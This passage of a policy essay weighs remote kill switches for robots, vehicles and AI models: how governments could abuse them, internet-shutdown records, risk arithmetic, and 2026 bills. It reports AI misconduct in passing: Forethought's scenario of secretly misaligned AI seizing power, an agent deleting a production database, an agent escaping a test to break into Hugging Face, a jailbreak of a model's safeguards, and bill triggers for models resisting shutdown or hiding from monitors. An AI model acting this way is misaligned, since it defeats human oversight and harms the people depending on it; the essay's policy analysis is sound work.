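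The local override that Anderson and Fuloria recommended for meters could also work for robots. A nurse could turn a physical key to restart a care robot after a false stop. A remote hijacker couldn't turn the key, so the override would do little to weaken protection against remote attacks. But a thief could use it to restart a stolen robot, and a well-meaning owner might restart one that still had malicious software on it. The override should therefore start the robot disconnected from the network and under manual control. Requiring more than one person to approve an order, known as split authorisation, would make it harder for one thief or corrupt official to issue it, though gathering approvals would take time.

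The most valuable restriction is to let the agency stop machines but not update them. Someone who stole the agency's key could then cause a huge and sometimes deadly outage, but could not turn the machines into weapons. But the agency could no longer remove malicious software itself or repair its own safety chips remotely. If its key were stolen and the chips had no secure way to accept a new one, technicians would have to visit every robot. A thousand technicians, each handling ten robots a day, would need 100 days to reach a million. The makers would keep their own update keys, so an attacker could hijack one maker's fleet at a time, as is already possible.

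## How could a government turn the switch against its own people?

Guarded rooms and offline keys protect a kill switch from thieves, but not from abuse by the official who signs the order to use it. A hostile government could abuse the switch in at least five ways, and Iran used versions of several of them on its internet in 2026.

### Stopping opponents' machines

Suppose a government wants to break up a protest movement. Officials collect names from arrest records and party membership lists, look them up in the register of machines, and sign an order that stops every vehicle and drone those people own. The movement loses the vans that carry food and medics, and the drones that film the police. The government could also stop every private vehicle near the main square for one evening and call it a safety measure. If the machines need permissions that expire, the government can let the permissions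 lapse, and the owners will see only an error message.

Iran has already built this kind of selective control for its internet. The authorities cut most people off in January 2026, during mass protests, and again from 28 February, when American and Israeli strikes began. ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026) explains that databases linking phone subscriptions to identities let the state disconnect the general public but keep its loyalists online through "white SIMs". Chatham House's *Iran’s internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (2026) describes evidence that Iran is moving towards a system in which people need approval and security clearance to get access at all. A government could use expiring permissions to control machines in much the same way.

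Selective control also makes abuse less harmful to the government itself. If a government stops every lorry in the capital, its own officials there soon run out of food, but if it stops only the 300 lorries that belong to opposition supporters, the shops stay full and it can do this often.

### Stopping rival institutions

In a *self-coup*, a leader who already holds office seizes unlawful power, perhaps after losing an election or when about to lose a vote in parliament. Regional police, parliament's guards and army units that refuse to take part could still resist. If their vehicles and drones carry the switch, the leader can order whoever controls it to shut them down minutes before announcing the takeover.

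To help a coup succeed, the switch might only need to delay opposing forces for a night. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. In one of its scenarios, a president with exclusive access to the best hacking AI uses it to break into the army's autonomous weapons, disables some of them, and uses the rest to impose martial law. If the law had already required a kill switch in those weapons, the president could have disabled the first group by signing an order instead of hacking them.

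Switching off police and army vehicles would be a nuisance today but not decisive, because the officers and soldiers could walk or borrow an old car. It would be much more dangerous if machines replaced many of those officers and soldiers.

### Threatening people's income

Many Iranians could not work during the shutdown. OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) cites the communications minister's figure of about 10 million people whose jobs depend on an internet connection. A member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce put the direct cost at $30–40 million a day. The state then sold internet access to some people. Gulf News' *Selective web access leaves most Iranians offline as elites log back on* describes "Pro Internet", a privileged service for certain professions and business owners. A 39-year-old worker paid around $11 for 50 gigabytes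 and said it was "out of necessity", to keep an income.

A farmer with one harvester or a driver with one taxi would be just as easy to pressure. The government could make renewal depend on paying taxes, then on having no criminal record, then on staying away from unauthorised protests, and each new condition would look like a small extension of the last.

The threat of a shutdown deters people even if the government rarely carries it out. If a city has 20,000 taxi drivers and the agency stops the cars of 200 who attended a protest, the other 19,800 will know that they could lose the use of their cars if they protest too. The agency's logs don't record the drivers who then stay away from protests, so a count of stopped machines would greatly understate this kind of abuse.

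### Spying and giving orders

A household robot may have cameras, microphones and a map of the home. A switch holder who can also update the robot's software could write a version that sends recordings to the police, sign it, and install it on one journalist's robot overnight. Restoring the ordinary version a month later would leave little evidence. The holder could also use an update to turn the robot against its owner, making it block a door or hold someone until the police arrive.

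No government is known to have done this to its citizens' robots. The danger is plausible because outsiders have already used security flaws to reach the cameras and controls of robot vacuums and humanoids, and a government with the power to update these machines could do the same without needing a flaw.

Limiting the holder to a stop command would prevent most of this, but a government could still use the switch for surveillance. If a million robots each renew an expiring permission once a day, the agency receives 365 million records a year showing which machines are in use, and the machines' network addresses may reveal roughly where they are. A government could use these records to learn which vans were near a meeting, without installing spyware.

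### Machines that nobody can stop

A government has a defensible reason to exempt its own machines from the switch. If the army's drones had one, an enemy who stole the key could ground them all on the first day of a war. The police could similarly argue that criminals might steal the key and disable police machines.

Iran's rulers exempted themselves from the internet shutdown. OPB reports that senior officials have phone cards that give them access to the global internet. In March, the monitoring group NetBlocks found that the only apparent exemptions were for high-ranking officials and state media (Combs, 2026, *Internet blackout leaves Iranians offline for one third of 2026*). The government said it was giving special access to people who could promote its message online (Iran International, 2026, *Iran keeps loyal voices online as public faces record internet blackout*). In Russia, President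 Putin tightened control over internet providers so that state-approved websites keep working during shutdowns, according to Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026).

If the law exempts police and army machines from carrying the switch, nobody can use it to stop them when they attack civilians, but including them lets a leader who controls the switch disable the parts of the state that resist a self-coup. An exemption becomes more dangerous as robots replace soldiers and police officers, because fewer people are left who might refuse an order.

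### Who might hold the switch by then

The switch would outlast the government that created it. An elected leader could turn hostile gradually while keeping full legal authority over the switch. A kill switch is meant for emergencies, so a leader who can declare an emergency may be able to use it legally. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state secretly attacks the country's own infrastructure, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. Courts, journalists and officials have the best chance of stopping an elected leader, because at first they still have their jobs.

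Coup plotters would get the switch by capturing the people and equipment that operate it. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, though they have become less common. The lawful government could also use the switch to stop the plotters' vehicles if it acted first, so both sides would try to secure it early.

An occupying army might capture the keys. The lock on the stolen Ukrainian harvesters reportedly worked because the occupiers didn't control it. If the keys had been in a captured government office, the occupiers could have unlocked those harvesters and disabled everyone else's. Officials could destroy the keys as the enemy approached, but machines that need their permissions renewed, including ambulances, would then stop within days.

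Nobody has documented an occupier taking over a kill switch of this kind. The closest figures are for internet shutdowns imposed by outsiders. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), the annual count by the digital rights group Access Now, lists 18 of these in 2025, across seven countries and occupied territories, including Ukraine, Palestine and Myanmar. These cases show that hostile outsiders want to disconnect a population, but not that an occupier would obtain working keys to a kill switch.

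An AI system could also gain control of a government. Forethought warns that people might attempt a coup with AI that seems obedient but secretly has other goals, and that if the coup succeeded, the AI might then take power itself. Such an AI could use the switch against people without stealing the key, by sending the holder orders that look lawful or by persuading the new rulers to replace a holder who asked questions.

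### Why rulers have needed other people

These routes are dangerous partly because they let a ruler act with less help. Forethought makes this argument about AI in general. Even dictators have needed soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy running, and all of these people can refuse. Mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so a plotter can't count on their support.

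If AI could fully replace soldiers and officials and obeyed one person, that person could stage a coup without persuading any soldiers to join. Forethought describes how this could happen even if nobody openly built an army for a coup. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and could reasonably ask that military robots follow the commander's orders. The designers might tell the robots to obey both the law and the commander without settling what to do when the two conflict. In a war or a crisis, the army might deploy the robots before anyone had solved this problem.

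The argument depends on machines that don't exist yet. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that the necessary AI was far beyond what was available, but might plausibly arrive within five or ten years. AI has advanced quickly since then, but humanoid robots are still rare and often need a remote human operator.

A kill switch would let a government disable machines without sending people to seize them. Suppose it wanted to take 10,000 vehicles off the road, and each seizure took two police officers an hour. That would take 1,000 officers 20 hours each, and any of them might refuse, warn the owner or fail to find the keys. With a switch, a few officials could disable all 10,000 vehicles in minutes. A government that can only stop machines would still need people to police the streets and make arrests.

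A leader can also replace a few officials much more easily than a police force. If 90% of the people who might run the agency would refuse an unlawful order, a leader who could keep dismissing them would find a willing one after ten attempts on average. At the same refusal rate, the leader would have to replace 90,000 of 100,000 police officers.

### When soldiers refuse

Research on uprisings supports the idea that rulers depend on their security forces, though the details are more complicated than Forethought's summary suggests. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared major campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. It argues that one reason is defection by soldiers, who have less to fear from joining protesters who are unarmed and could suffer more, personally and politically, for shooting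 them. In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused orders to fire on demonstrators, and the president lost power.

A later count, in Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), is less encouraging. Among the 565 campaigns that had begun and ended by 2019, about 51% of the nonviolent ones succeeded. But since 2010, fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and only 8% of violent ones have succeeded. Chenoweth thinks the main cause is that movements have changed. The average campaign involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s, compared with a peak of 1.3% since 2010. Governments have therefore become better at surviving protests even without robot soldiers, so human refusal was already a weaker check than it used to be.

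Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, found that nonviolent campaigns make security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support, while desertion and switching sides are more common in violent campaigns. Of these forms of refusal, shirking is probably the one a kill switch would remove most completely. A police officer told to find an activist's van can search slowly, but a van with a working switch stops as soon as it receives the order.

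The closest human equivalent of a loyal machine is a soldier whose career depends on one ruler. In *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships*, Chin, Song and Wright (2022) measured how far rulers of dictatorships from 1946 to 2010 had personalised their security forces, for example by creating a personal paramilitary force or promoting officers for loyalty. They theorise that such officers defend the ruler to the end because they would lose everything if the ruler fell, and that potential protesters know this.

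The results are consistent with this. A large nonviolent uprising began in 3.8% of the years in the sample. An increase of one standard deviation in personalisation, a fairly ordinary difference between regimes, lowered that chance by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. When uprisings did happen, personalised forces repressed them more harshly, especially in the first year. The chance of a transition to democracy fell by a little over two percentage points. That is about as large as the average yearly chance, so the exact size deserves little trust, but the direction is the same throughout.

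Rulers who promote officers for loyalty may end up with less competent ones, and units that miss out on favours may turn against the ruler. Chin and colleagues point out that incompetence matters less for shooting unarmed protesters than for fighting a war. Loyal machines might avoid both problems, since programming a robot to obey one person doesn't make it a worse shot, and robots don't resent better-paid units. A ruler with a kill switch could also stop the vehicles of any human units that began to waver.

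Other studies disagree about how rulers can prevent defection. Dworschak (2020) found that defection becomes less likely when a country divides its security forces into specialised branches. According to a summary in Peace Science Digest, the likelihood falls from 76% to 14% when an average country goes from minimal to moderate specialisation. But *Military Defection* (Dahl, 2016) found that defection was more likely under rulers who had used a broad set of measures to protect themselves from their own forces. The two findings may be compatible, because dividing an army by task is different from setting its parts against each other. They suggest that rulers often fail to secure reliable obedience from people, which would make machines more attractive to them.

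Soldiers who refuse orders are not always good for democracy. Ashley studied nonviolent revolutions from 1945 to 2013 and found that defection raised the risk of later coups and civil wars, because the defectors kept their weapons and ambitions. Maurer (2025) examines what happens when an American commander defies an apparently lawful presidential order to use force at home, and argues that existing military law and theory offer no way to avoid this conflict. A human commander can at least hesitate in that situation, but the designers of a robot, or of the rules for a kill switch, would have to decide in advance what counts as an unlawful order.

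### How often do governments use the off switches they have?

Government internet shutdowns are the closest thing to a measured record of states using a central off switch on their own people. Rosson and Anthonio documented at least 313 in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Conflict led to 125 of the 2025 shutdowns, and protests or political instability led to 64. Twelve were related to elections, and six of those are also counted among the protest cases.

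Governments also shut down the internet for much smaller problems. Six countries imposed 11 shutdowns to stop students from cheating in exams, and Iraq was responsible for six of them. Campaigners count each exam period as one shutdown, so Iraq's six include 36 separate nationwide cuts between May and September. The use of a robot kill switch could expand in the same way, from stopping mass hijackings to collecting unpaid parking fines.

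The shutdowns often accompanied violence. In 2025, 70 of them coincided with grave abuses such as murder, torture or apparent war crimes. An aid worker in Tamu, Myanmar, said people there had learned to run for underground shelters when the phone signal dropped, because it meant an air strike was coming. By 12 February 2026, a rights group had confirmed 7,002 killings in the Iranian unrest that the January shutdown helped to hide. The shutdowns made it harder for people to warn each other and for anyone to prove what had happened, though they did not necessarily cause these deaths.

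Three other patterns in internet shutdowns bear on a robot switch. Authorities publicly acknowledged only 33% of protest-related shutdowns, excluding India, where the law requires the government to publish its orders. They also cut satellite internet, which people use as an alternative, 14 times, up from four the year before. Seventy-five shutdowns continued into 2026, and Rosson and Anthonio (2026) warn in *Deliberately forgotten* that shutdowns without an end date are becoming more common every year. A rule that lets an agency stop machines "until further notice" would invite the same problem.

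Public criticism and high costs don't seem to deter these governments. In September 2026 the telecoms company Vodafone, which has a commercial interest in keeping its networks running, said that shutdowns often fail to achieve what governments want, but the number of shutdowns still rose.

These figures are uncertain, however. The Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* tracker lists only 96 shutdowns in 14 countries since January 2025, less than a third of Access Now's total for 2025 alone. Access Now's count includes deliberate slowdowns, blocks on single apps and the shutdowns that outsiders imposed. But Rosson and Anthonio say that it probably misses some cases.

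Myanmar, India and Pakistan account for 180 of the 313 shutdowns, or 58%, and most countries had none. Nearly every government could order its internet providers to disconnect people, so most governments with this power didn't use it that year. But not all the governments that used it were dictatorships. India, the largest democracy, had 65 shutdowns.

Governments might be less tempted to use a robot switch than an internet switch. Phones help protesters organise and spread videos of police violence, while few people currently need a robot to do either. Stopping moving machines is also more dangerous, so officials might hesitate longer. But a robot switch could also be more tempting, because a government can stop one person's van without inconveniencing anyone else, and possibly without anyone outside the agency noticing. The internet shutdown figures are good evidence that some governments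 will use a central switch repeatedly and for trivial reasons, but we can't use them to estimate which effect would be larger or how often governments would shut down robots.

### The case that these fears go too far

A kill switch would probably add little to the power of a settled dictatorship, which already has overwhelming force. It can send armed police to a farm to stop a tractor, and if it has decided to kill its opponents, their delivery robots won't protect them. The switch could matter more to a government that is just becoming a dictatorship, because it still has to worry about which police officers will obey.

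Private robots might also be a poor counterweight to the state. Violent campaigns have done badly even against governments without robots. Since 2010, 8% have succeeded, so there is little reason to think that armed citizens with drones would do better. The largest private fleets would belong to companies rather than citizens. Forethought describes a scenario in which a company automates its factories and builds a huge workforce of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, which neutralise the country's leaders.

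A government-held switch could help prevent that coup. The executive planning it would presumably leave the switch out of the drones, but the law would have required one in the robots that run the factory, and the government could end production by stopping those. The switch could therefore lower the risk that a private individual seizes power, while raising the risk of tyranny by the state. Critics who consider only abuse by the state overlook this benefit.

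But people can use machines to check the state without fighting. Chenoweth's evidence suggests that unarmed movements succeed through numbers and disruption, for example in general strikes. These movements need ordinary vehicles to bring people together and supply them. A switch would do more damage to such a movement than to an armed rebellion, because the rebels would remove the switches first.

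In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the writer Scott Alexander argues that strict hardware rules would not lead to a police state. He is discussing Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI chips together. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Eventually either country could halt the chips remotely, and "cruder kill switches" might suffice until the technology was ready.

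Alexander compares this with the American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register, and pharmacies must record each sale in a database that doctors can see. The rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but they haven't turned the country into a dictatorship. Alexander estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance, with little effect on anyone else. People already accept a good deal of monitoring. Banks check who their customers are, and about a dozen OpenAI employees once debated whether to report a ChatGPT user to the police.

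This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that registering dangerous hardware leads automatically to tyranny, but it applies only partly to robots. An H100 chip costs $40,000 and usually sits in a large company's data centre, whereas a switch on cars would affect millions of households. The comparison with medicines also leaves out the most important feature of a kill switch, because the government can inspect a Xanax factory but can't make the pills in one person's cupboard stop working.

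Alexander concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power and drop the parts that spread it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, raises this as its main complaint about surveillance. The plan limits how much data AI companies keep about consumers, but a government could remove that protection and keep its access to everything else. In a later exchange, the critic adds that either country might use the off switch for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI, such as crippling a rival's economy. One of the plan's authors replied that governments could also turn authoritarian under every alternative, and that Plan A at least spreads advanced AI across more companies and countries.

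That reply works for Plan A only because the plan includes measures that spread power. A bare kill-switch law gives one body a new power over everyone's machines without any such measures. Any protections come from separate rules, which a later government could repeal while keeping the switch.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Opponents of drastic AI controls also argue that people can recover from some disasters but not others. After a mass hijacking, even a deadly one, the survivors can repair the robots and change the law. But a government that uses its controls to entrench itself may prevent anyone from ever removing those controls. The danger is greatest when democracy is already weakening, because the people who inherit the switch are then more likely to abuse it.

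Dictatorships have always ended, because dictators die, their allies betray them or their armies lose. Forethought argues that advanced AI could change this, because a coup leader could replace even close allies with loyal AI systems, which could go on pursuing the leader's goals far into the future. A kill switch could help such a regime survive by letting it stop any machine that a future resistance relied on, though the switch alone would not make the regime permanent.

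The argument is weakened by the fact that attacks can also do permanent damage. If a rogue AI took control of enough robots to take over the world, nobody would recover from that either, and a switch that stopped it would have prevented the worst outcome. Irreversibility is a reason to count lasting tyranny as very bad, but it doesn't show that the switch raises the risk of such a tyranny by more than it lowers the risk of a permanent AI takeover.

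### How much added risk would cancel the benefit?

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a major attack over the next 30 years, and that it would do 100 units of harm. If the switch prevents 30% of the harm, as in the earlier rough estimate, it saves on average

0.10 × 100 × 0.30 = 3 units

Now suppose that a lasting tyranny would do 1,000 units of harm. The switch loses its whole benefit if it raises the chance of tyranny over the same 30 years by

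3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points

That is one chance in 333. If the country holds an election every four years, that is about 0.04 percentage points per term, or one chance in 2,500. The table shows how the threshold moves when one assumption changes and the others stay the same. The figures for short and long attacks come from the earlier example in which the stop order took 57 minutes.

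| Assumption | Harm saved | Added chance of tyranny that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 3 units | 0.3 percentage points |
| Chance of an attack is 1% | 0.3 units | 0.03 points |
| Attack lasts an hour, so the switch prevents 2.5% | 0.25 units | 0.025 points |
| Attack lasts a day, so the switch prevents 48% | 4.8 units | 0.48 points |
| Tyranny costs 100 units | 3 units | 3 points |
| Tyranny costs 10,000 units | 3 units | 0.03 points |

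The threshold ranges from 0.025 to 3 percentage points, a factor of 120, although each row changes only one number. The sum also leaves out the switch's effect on private coups. If the switch lowered the chance of an equally bad private tyranny by 0.1 percentage points, it would save another unit and raise the threshold in the first row to 0.4 points.

Nobody knows the right numbers, and some may be impossible to measure. No one has carried out a mass hijacking of dangerous robots, so the 10% is a guess. The harm from tyranny depends on how long it would last and on how much weight people give to freedom and future generations, which is partly a moral question.

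The added chance of tyranny is the hardest number to estimate. Suppose 1% of countries without a switch fell into lasting tyranny over some period, and 1.3% of countries with one. A study would need about 20,000 countries in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference, and the world has about 200. Experts will have to rely on judgement, and small disagreements between them can reverse the result. On the first row's assumptions, the switch brings a net gain of two units if it adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of tyranny, but a net loss of seven if it adds one percentage point.

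## What powers have governments proposed or taken?

The law behind a kill switch sets who may order a shutdown, on what evidence and for how long, so it partly determines how easily a government could abuse the switch. American and British politicians proposed several kill-switch laws in 2026, but nearly all target AI models and data centres rather than robots, drones or cars. The United States also took two AI models offline that year under a law written for exports.

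| Measure | What the government could stop | Who decides | What has to happen first | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export control order, June 2026 | Foreign access to two Anthropic models | Commerce Department | No published test | Lifted after 18 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act, United States | The largest commercial AI systems | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident, such as ten deaths or a model resisting shutdown | In a House committee in late November |
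| Amendments to a British cyber security bill | Data centres and the AI systems in them | A minister | An AI emergency | The government rejected the idea in September |
| Anthropic's draft bill, United States | AI models | A court, at the government's request | Proof of an imminent catastrophic risk | A draft that Anthropic has promised to revise |

### Two models offline within hours

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. Anthropic can't reliably tell its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026) called the practical effect "a global kill switch" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

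The department most likely relied on export control rules, which let it impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by letter, without the usual public consultation. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible but doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The government had not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

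The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards and that the result amounted to a working cyberweapon. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow gap that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about. The defence secretary, whose department was in a legal fight with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. Outsiders therefore had no good way to tell whether the order was a security measure or was motivated by a grudge.

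Anthropic cooperated instead of suing. The government let a small group of vetted users back into Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

The order affected far more users than its wording required, because Anthropic could not stop only some of them. A robot kill switch without an accurate register would have the same problem. An agency that wanted to stop one gang's drones might have to ground every drone of that model.

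### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to suspend or shut down their systems, and would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order them to use it. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill on 23 July.

The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Before giving an emergency order, the Secretary would have to determine that at least one of these had happened outside structured testing:

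- the system interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million of damage;
- it hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The last condition is by far the broadest. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu 2026) describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April while trying to fix a login problem. Nobody died, but a Secretary could plausibly call that a loss of control. Most widely used models have probably done something similar at least once, so a Secretary who wanted a pretext might find one easily. The main limit is that the order must be proportionate to the incident.

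The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but wouldn't need their agreement. No court would have to approve the order beforehand.

The bill would also allow emergency orders against particular accounts or users. Companies would have to be able to suspend any account or user that the Secretary identified as posing a risk, including a risk of breaking the law or the company's own terms of service. This makes sense if one criminal is misusing a model, since the alternative is to cut off everyone. But a government would also want this kind of precise control to use against its opponents.

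Speed is a weak point. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, whereas researchers have proposed isolating infected robots within 10 seconds. The Secretary could issue an order sooner after learning of an attack from another source, and the company would then have to confirm "as soon as practicable" that it had carried out the order.

An order would have no end date, and the bill requires no periodic review. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the system would stay off in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. A company that used the full 48 hours could be offline for a week before it learned that it had lost. It would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The bill gives these rights only to the company, so a hospital that relied on the model could not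 appeal under it.

The bill would require a report to Congress on each order but sets no deadline. Nonpublic information that companies submitted would be exempt from freedom of information laws. The public would quickly notice if a popular model became unavailable, but might never hear about an order against a few accounts.

A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and the chance of a hearing. The smallest company covered takes in $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, so it could hardly afford to resist. A company that takes in $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day, could pay the fine for quite a while. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that the scheme would still depend on private companies' cooperation.

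### The incidents behind the bill

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), presents the bill as a response to both this attack and the June dispute over Anthropic's models.

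The bill would probably not have authorised an emergency order in either the Hugging Face attack or the June dispute. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill excludes structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agent escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming, a common kind of test, as taking place in a controlled environment. Even then, the bill would not cover the model, because no customer could use it. In the June dispute, a tester had found a weakness, but Anthropic's models had not caused any of the incidents listed in the bill.

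In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new session in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that Kennedy planned a separate Senate bill requiring developers to build in a shutdown mechanism, but that senators from both parties expected no AI bill to advance.

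### Could the act reach robots?

The bill's definition of an AI system includes hardware that uses AI to operate autonomously. A firm that rented out robots running on a very expensive model might be covered once it earned $500 million a year from them. Robots sold outright would probably not be covered, because the bill applies only when the company provides the system through a hosted service or something similar. Humanoid sales are still so small that few robot firms are likely to be near the threshold.

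The Secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year, after considering factors such as national security and the burden on small firms. A later Secretary might use an update to bring in more robot makers without a new vote in Congress.

An order against a model in a data centre could also stop robots that depend on it, perhaps while they are lifting a patient. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup or an older version. The bill does not require anyone to check that machines relying on the model can stop safely.

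### Why Britain said no

The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let regulations give a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or the AI systems in them, during an AI emergency. The campaign group ControlAI published the text as *Alex Sobel's amendment*. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the test for using the powers as a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security.

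An order shutting down a whole data centre to stop one AI system would also stop every other customer's services. If hospitals kept their records there, the order could endanger their patients.

In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar amendment and called it a "vital safety net" (ITPro, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected the idea in September. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, 2026). The government argued that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available abroad (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026).

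This objection is reasonable against a national switch for AI models, since a copy running in Texas can attack a British hospital over the internet. It is much weaker against a switch for robots, because a robot has to be in Britain to drive into pedestrians there, and a switch built into it would work wherever its software came from.

The UK government proposed its own amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help officials learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) argues that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. These are mainly powers to find out what companies are doing, and a government would also need them if it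 later wanted to order a shutdown.

British companies also have reason to worry about switches held by foreign governments. The US government's June order against Anthropic cut off customers worldwide. ITPro cites a survey by Proton in which 74% of respondents were worried about losing access to services. Proton sells alternatives to American cloud services, so it benefits from that worry.

### California's panel and Anthropic's draft

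California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on AI in September. *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models* (Chen, 2026) reports that the order calls for an expert panel to develop new safety measures. The order is a much earlier step than a bill with triggers and penalties. A power to shut down private companies' models would normally also need a statute, so the important terms depend on the panel's advice and how legislators act on it.

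Shortly before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

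Anthropic's draft differs from Lieu's bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, mainly in requiring the government to persuade a judge before a model is stopped. Under Lieu's bill, the model stops and the company argues afterwards. Had Anthropic's draft been law in June, the government would have had to prove its claims about the cyberweapon, and Anthropic could have answered them, before anyone lost access. However, a fast-moving attack could be over before the hearing.

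The two bills also require different kinds of evidence. The act requires an incident that has already occurred, so a Secretary might have to wait until ten people had died. The draft would let the government act before anyone was hurt, but it is hard to prove that a catastrophe is imminent when experts disagree. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill before Congress, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in making its products hard to block. The draft would also override some state laws, and the company has said it will rewrite the wording that does so.

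### What applies to robots, drones and cars

China's draft standards for humanoid robots cover physical machines, but they would give the off switch for a robot's emotional mode to the user, not the state. Stan reports that the ethics standard would also require robots to disclose that they are robots and to get users' consent before intimate contact. The other eight planned standards include ones on cryptography, data recording and "whole-machine management". The public had one week to comment, from 3 to 9 December.

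The ethics standard would also set duties for makers, operators and regulators. Its tamper-proof identifiers would help people injured by robots, but a government that later wanted a kill switch could use them to pick out particular people's machines.

Section 24220 of the US Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 is the measure people most often call a kill switch for cars. It directs the road safety agency, NHTSA, to require technology in new cars that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. The technology would act on data from the car's own sensors. The section does not give police or any other officials a remote command, so it does not create a government-held kill switch. NHTSA missed the November 2024 deadline for a final rule.

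Drivers could still have good reasons to dislike it. If the technology wrongly stopped one sober driver in every 100,000 trips, and people made 100 million trips a day, it would strand 1,000 drivers daily. A car with this technology would also be easier to convert to remote control, especially if its maker can already update the software. But that would take a further decision, and people should be able to oppose that decision without misdescribing the present law.

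The Preventing Emerging Threats Act of 2018 lets the US Departments of Homeland Security and Justice jam a drone's control signal, take over its controls or destroy it without the owner's consent if it threatens certain protected places or events. This power relies on equipment outside the drone, usually fairly close to it, so officials can use it to protect a stadium but not to ground 10,000 drones across the country with one command.

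Under California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, emergency officials can send the operator of driverless cars a message marking out an area, such as the area around a fire. From July 2026, the company must respond within two minutes by directing its fleet to leave or avoid that area. The company keeps control of the cars, and officials can't use the message to reprogram them. This suits an emergency much better than a 15-day reporting deadline, but it would fail if a hijacker had taken over the company's servers.

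Lieu also mentions recalls, which American regulators can order for cars with serious safety defects. The maker must fix the defect, but the owner can usually keep driving until then. The American restrictions on new foreign-made robots also allow existing ones to keep running. None of these laws requires a central stop command in everyone's machines.

### The argument over clear authority

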